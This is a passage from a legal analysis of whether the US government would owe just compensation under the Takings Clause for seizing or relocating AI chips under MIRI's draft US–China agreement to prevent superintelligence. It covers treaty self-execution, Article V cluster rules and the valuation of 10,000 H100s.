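Chips that officials take into government custody are like the Russian ships and the coal mine, because their owner does not depend on a foreign court or a foreign government for their value. The government could argue, borrowing from *Abrahim-Youri*, that anyone who buys powerful AI chips should expect diplomacy to affect them. That is a fair point about export sales, but a company that buys chips for use in Virginia has much less reason to expect officials to take them.

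Two wartime cases give the government a stronger argument against paying if it does not want to use the chips. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not recover compensation for storage facilities in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from approaching Japanese troops. A President might claim that AI chips pose a similar danger. But Caltex's facilities were in the path of an invading army, while a planned program to destroy lawful chips over months would look much more like a public project whose cost the public should share.

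The other case, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), resembles an order to shut down a data center. In 1942 the government made gold mines close so that their workers would move to mines more useful to the war. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. An owner ordered to leave chips idle in a locked building would have to explain why the same reasoning did not apply. The owner could point out that the wartime order was temporary and left the gold in the ground, whereas chips lose most of their value within a few years.

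### Foreign companies with chips in Virginia

Foreigners with property in the United States can also claim just compensation. In the Russian ship case, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected the company because the two countries were not at war, even though the United States did not recognize the Soviet government. Fletcher took the same view in the Bali case, where some of the relatives lived in Australia. The amendment protects "persons", and she would not apply different rules to people suing over the same crash.

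Foreign companies may find it harder to get into court. A statute lets foreign citizens sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government. The Russian company avoided this problem because the law that authorized the requisition of the ships gave every owner a right to sue. A chip treaty with no implementing statute would provide no such right, so a foreign company would have to prove that its own country lets Americans sue its government.

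A foreign company's chips outside the United States have even less protection. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), an Uzbek woman claimed that local officials had demolished her cafeteria beside the American embassy in Tashkent at the embassy's request. The Federal Circuit rejected her claim because she had no substantial connection with the United States. Seery had sued successfully over a house in Austria, but she was an American citizen.

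The greatest risk for a foreign owner is that its own government will agree to compensate it in place of the United States. A chip agreement might require China to compensate Chinese companies for chips in Virginia, and the United States to compensate American companies for chips in China. *Hannevig* would then be a strong precedent against a Chinese company that sued in Washington. A company that held its chips through an American subsidiary would be in a better position, because the subsidiary would normally count as an American owner.

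## A draft US–China chip agreement applied to one owner

MIRI's draft agreement is detailed enough to show what these cases would mean for a particular American company. MIRI published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and later versions keep the same terms. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the same fifteen articles and 16-chip threshold. The version published in a conference's proceedings in July 2026 omits the articles and refers readers to the 2025 text.

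The newer draft is called an agreement, while an earlier version, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was called a treaty. The title makes no difference in American law, and none of the newer draft's fifteen articles covers how a country should approve the agreement.

### What Article V requires

Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place or connected fast enough to work together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would qualify. Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every such cluster and bring it into a monitored facility. It would declare these facilities to the Coalition Technical Body,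 the international agency that coordinates monitoring, and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

Any later transfer would need the agency's approval and at least 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission.

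Article V does not require governments to own the chips. According to the draft's commentary, large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, while smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data center, where their owners would use them remotely. An appendix allows sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stay if inspectors can secure them, and requires clusters of fewer than 1,000 to move. It has no clear rule for sizes in between, including a company with exactly 10,000 H100s, though that company could probably stay if its building was secure.

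The commentary also suggests that the United States might carry out Article V "through the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause". But the clause only limits what the government may do with authority it gets elsewhere, and does not itself authorize any official to seize property.

The commentary gives two better examples just before that remark: the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Clean Air Act amendments that banned ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. In both cases Congress passed a statute that put the duty on companies.

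### Whose duty is it?

Article V begins "Each Party ensures", and the parties are countries, so an American court would probably read it as a promise between governments, like the one in *Medellín*. The 120-day deadline and the 16-chip threshold are precise, but they specify what a government must achieve, not how. Article V does not order an owner to deliver chips, name an official to collect them, or let anyone enforce it in court.

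The procedure for handling violations supports the same reading. If China thought the United States had left clusters outside the declared facilities, it could demand an explanation, and the United States would have five days to give one. China could then go to the Executive Council, which would act by consensus and start with the United States and China as its only members. The Council could require a country to give up AI hardware, but the United States could apparently block that decision. In *Medellín*, Chief Justice Roberts gave weight to a similar veto.

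Article IX, on AI research, requires each country to pass any statutes it needs to punish forbidden research, while Article V has no such requirement. A government lawyer could argue that the drafters may therefore have thought Article V could work without a statute. This argument is weak because Article IX is about penalties, and the commentary on Article V itself cites statutes as the way to control private industry.

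Article XII of the draft comes closest to granting a power to seize chips. It lists "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" among the actions a country may take to stop someone from developing superintelligence. But the article concerns which actions other countries will not treat as aggression. If it authorized an American official to enter a data center in Virginia, it would seem to authorize a Chinese official to do the same.

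The draft also lets the head of the Coalition Technical Body, an international official, lower the 16-chip threshold immediately in an urgent case. The change would last thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it for longer. According to the commentary, the new threshold could be eight chips. If Article V were self-executing, that change could immediately impose a legal duty on a university with ten H100s, without a vote in either house of Congress.

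American courts would probably resist that. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group tried to enforce pesticide limits that the members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed on after the United States ratified the treaty. The federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not enforce those later decisions as law.

The draft leaves the exact definition of "AI chips" to an unwritten annex. That vagueness could help a laboratory with unusual hardware, but a company with 10,000 H100s could hardly claim to be unsure whether Article V covered it, since the draft uses the H100 as its unit of measurement. The company could more reasonably complain that the text does not settle where its chips must go, because the agency could ask for further consolidation at any time.

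### One company and four versions of the agreement

Suppose an American company owns 10,000 H100s in one building in Virginia. It trains its own models on some and rents out the rest. The Coalition Technical Body concludes that inspectors cannot secure the building, and a federal official tells the company to deliver every chip to a government site. The company's legal position depends on how the United States joined the agreement and what the agreement says.

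| Version | Does the company have a duty? | Who can enforce it? | What can the company sue for? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole executive agreement | No | Nobody, in an American court | An order to stop the collection | Nobody, unless officials have taken the chips and a court awards compensation |
| Article II treaty with the draft's wording | Almost certainly not | China, against the United States, through diplomacy | An order to stop the collection | The same |
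| Article II treaty that orders owners to deliver chips | Probably, but without a close precedent | The federal government, by suing the company | A ruling on whether the treaty applies, then compensation | The Judgment Fund, after the company wins |
| Treaty and statute | Yes | The agency Congress chooses, with warrants and penalties | Compensation, or more of it | An appropriation, or the Judgment Fund |

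Under a sole executive agreement, the company could rely on *Youngstown* to refuse to surrender its chips. It should ask a federal district court for an injunction before they are removed. If it sued only after losing the chips, *Seery* would support its claim for compensation, but it might still have to prove that the official's action was legally the government's.

If the wording stayed the same, the Senate's consent would strengthen the United States' promise to China, but the company would still have made no promise of its own. Article V allows the government only 120 days, whereas Congress took about eighteen months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect to pass its implementing act. A President could avoid an early breach by waiting to ratify until Congress had passed a statute.

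The negotiators would have to rewrite Article V to bind the company directly. A suitable clause might require anyone who owns a covered cluster in the United States to deliver the chips to a named federal site by a fixed date, and authorize federal district courts to order delivery. The Senate could add a declaration that the clause was self-executing. China would not have to accept the same wording for its own companies, because each country could have a separate annex.

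With that text, the government would have a serious case, because it could sue the company and a judge would have a rule to apply. The company would argue that no treaty has ever been used this way against an American owner's lawful property, and it might persuade a judge that only Congress can authorize a seizure on this scale. The government would probably have the better argument about the text. Its case would be much weaker if officials tried to take the chips without going to court first.

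Some practical problems would remain even if the government won. Owners would have to report their chips before anyone could sue them, yet the treaty probably could not make hiding chips a crime. Congress would also have to appropriate money for trucks, guards and a new building to hold 10,000 chips, because the Judgment Fund would not cover those expenses.

A statute would solve most of these problems. Congress could require owners to register, set penalties, provide for warrants, and let an American agency decide whether to adopt a lower threshold. The draft's appendix suggests ways to make owners more willing to cooperate. The government could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in monitored facilities with subsidized electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repaired and hid them. The company could still argue that the government's price was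 too low, but it would be unlikely to keep the chips in its own building.

### What 10,000 H100s are worth

MIRI's 2025 estimate of about $500,000 for 16 H100s comes to about $31,250 each, or $312.5 million for 10,000. The price was somewhat lower by August 2026, when Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of an online marketplace, listed an H100 at $25,860, or $258.6 million for 10,000. The same page includes a quote, labeled as illustrative, for new eight-chip servers at $243,400 each, or about $304 million for 10,000 chips.

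The bill for the hardware would probably be between $260 million and $310 million, plus networking equipment and the cost of removing the chips.

Rental prices could support a larger claim. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the lower rate, 10,000 chips running all year would bring in $240 million, almost as much as they cost to buy. Some chips would sit idle, and the company would have to pay for electricity, staff and the building. Its lawyers would still argue that hardware capable of earning this much revenue must be worth more than its listed price.

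The government would answer that nobody pays more for a chip than it costs to buy another one, and that just compensation normally covers the property itself, not the profits the owner hoped to make with it. This answer is good in an ordinary market but would be less convincing under a chip agreement, because the company might not be able to buy replacements.

Older chips do not always lose value as quickly as people expect. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, reports that H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, even though NVIDIA's share price had fallen by almost half since October. It adds that tighter credit may explain the rise. A company that lost its chips in November could therefore have had a stronger claim than a year earlier.

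Courts would have more evidence of prices for used chips than they once did. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported the opening of a market for them in July. But few buyers want 10,000 used chips at once, and Stoa notes that price varies with quantity, condition and urgency, among other things. Both sides would hire experts, whose estimates could easily differ by tens of millions of dollars.

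### If the agreement itself changes the price

News of a chip agreement could make chip prices collapse before the government collected any chips. If the price fell by half from $25,860, the company's hardware would lose about $129 million in value. The government might then offer only the lower price.

The company would have a good reply in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a case about land for a federal reservoir. The Supreme Court held that compensation must not reflect a drop in value caused by the prospect of the taking. Otherwise the government could announce a seizure, wait for the price to fall, and pay the lower price.

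That rule might not cover the whole drop in price. The draft would also ban AI training above a fixed amount of computation, and 10,000 H100s could reach that limit in a little over a day. Buyers would pay less for chips that nobody could use for large training runs, even if they did not expect the government to take the chips. The government would call this an ordinary effect of regulation and cite *Commodities Trading*, the wartime pepper case.

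The company would answer that the training ban and the collection of chips were parts of one program, announced on the same day. It probably has the better argument if the same treaty or statute contains both. The government would have a stronger case if the training ban had come years earlier and the market had already adjusted to it. Either way, the company could not claim compensation for a fall in the chips' value that would have happened anyway, such as one caused by a new and faster chip.

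An agreement could also make the chips more valuable, because the draft would let the Executive Council limit the number of new AI chips made each year, while companies would still want chips to run existing models. But in *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court held that owners could not collect the value a federal project had added to land the government was already likely to need for that project. The company should therefore expect to receive roughly what its chips would have been worth without the agreement.

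### Relocation with remote access

If the government moved the chips to a supervised site but let the company keep using them, the company would lose much less. It would still own the hardware, run permitted work and collect rent from customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says in its commentary that this is not "overly onerous", because cloud customers already use chips in other people's buildings.

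That comparison is incomplete because a cloud customer chooses the provider, signs a contract and can leave, while the company in Virginia would not have chosen its arrangement. It could not enter the site freely to repair a server, and it would need an international agency's approval to move its chips elsewhere. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which might make the chips unsuitable for some permitted work.

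Courts could reasonably disagree about whether this is a taking. The company would cite *Horne*, in which raisin growers won even though they kept a right to part of the proceeds from the raisins they handed over. The government would answer that those growers had lost the use of their raisins, while the company could still use its chips every day. The outcome might depend largely on how well the remote access worked.

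The amount at stake would also be different, because even if the company won, it could not claim the full price of hardware it still owned. It might claim moving costs, any damage, and income lost while the chips were offline. At October's transaction rate, the lost rental income on 10,000 H100s would be about $20 million a month. If the new site charged more for space and electricity, the company would presumably ask for the difference as well.

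Small owners would be the most likely to have to move their chips. A laboratory with 24 H100s would lose about $47,000 in rent in the same month, which might not justify a lawsuit against the United States. A statute with a simple claims process would help that laboratory more than a constitutional right to sue.

Remote access would also end if the draft's shutdown rule applied to the new site. If the United States withdrew from the agreement, Article XV would require it to send all its covered clusters to a place abroad approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. The company would then lose its chips completely, and its claim would be for their full value. Like Article V, Article XV applies to the country, so officials would still need separate authority to act against the company.

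### AI companies and the Takings Clause today

AI companies and their defenders already rely on the Takings Clause in disputes that do not involve chips. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of major AI companies, which he called a one-time tax. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this would plainly be a taking despite the tax label. A demand for a company's chips would take its property just as directly.

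The same post cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking because a building's owner had to give up a small part of the roof for cable television equipment. A company that kept its chips in its own data center could cite that case to argue that any permanent cameras and sensors the draft's inspectors might install are also a taking. The government would probably owe little for the space.

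The post also describes a way for the government to avoid a direct seizure. The Trump administration had used pressure and subsidies to get shares in companies such as Intel, and had considered doing the same with AI companies. The post argues that this may also be illegal, but less obviously so. A President without a chip statute might try something similar, for example by offering a cloud company favorable treatment if it moved its chips "voluntarily". The company would then find it harder to prove that the government had taken anything.

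The main court case concerns a disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including its sources and whether it is under copyright. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. As of June 2026, xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*).

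Musser expects more such cases because AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets and can lose their rights to a secret once it becomes public. The law is uncertain. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it used a company's data after promising to keep it secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their products' ingredients, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

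The draft would require far more than California does. A company would have to report in advance any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, an amount 10,000 H100s could reach in about 17 minutes. The report would include all the training code and data, and the run could not begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it. The Coalition Technical Body would have to protect commercial secrets, but Article X also requires it to give both governments all its information unfiltered.

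An AI company might worry more about inspectors seeing its trade secrets than about losing its hardware. The US government could argue that supervised access is not publication and that the secrets would keep their value. The company would answer that the Chinese government could pass them to a competitor. If the United States had promised confidentiality to get the information, *Monsanto* would strengthen the company's claim.

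Musser's advice for lawmakers would suit a chip statute too. The law in *Philip Morris* had no way to pay the companies, while the one in *Monsanto* sent disputes over payment to arbitration first. Congress could create a process like the one in *Monsanto* for both chips and trade secrets. A court would then have less reason to block the whole program, and owners might get paid sooner. Musser also mentions the exception for emergencies, which defeated the oil companies' claim in *Caltex*, but it would be hard to apply to an agreement that gave officials 120 days to collect the chips.
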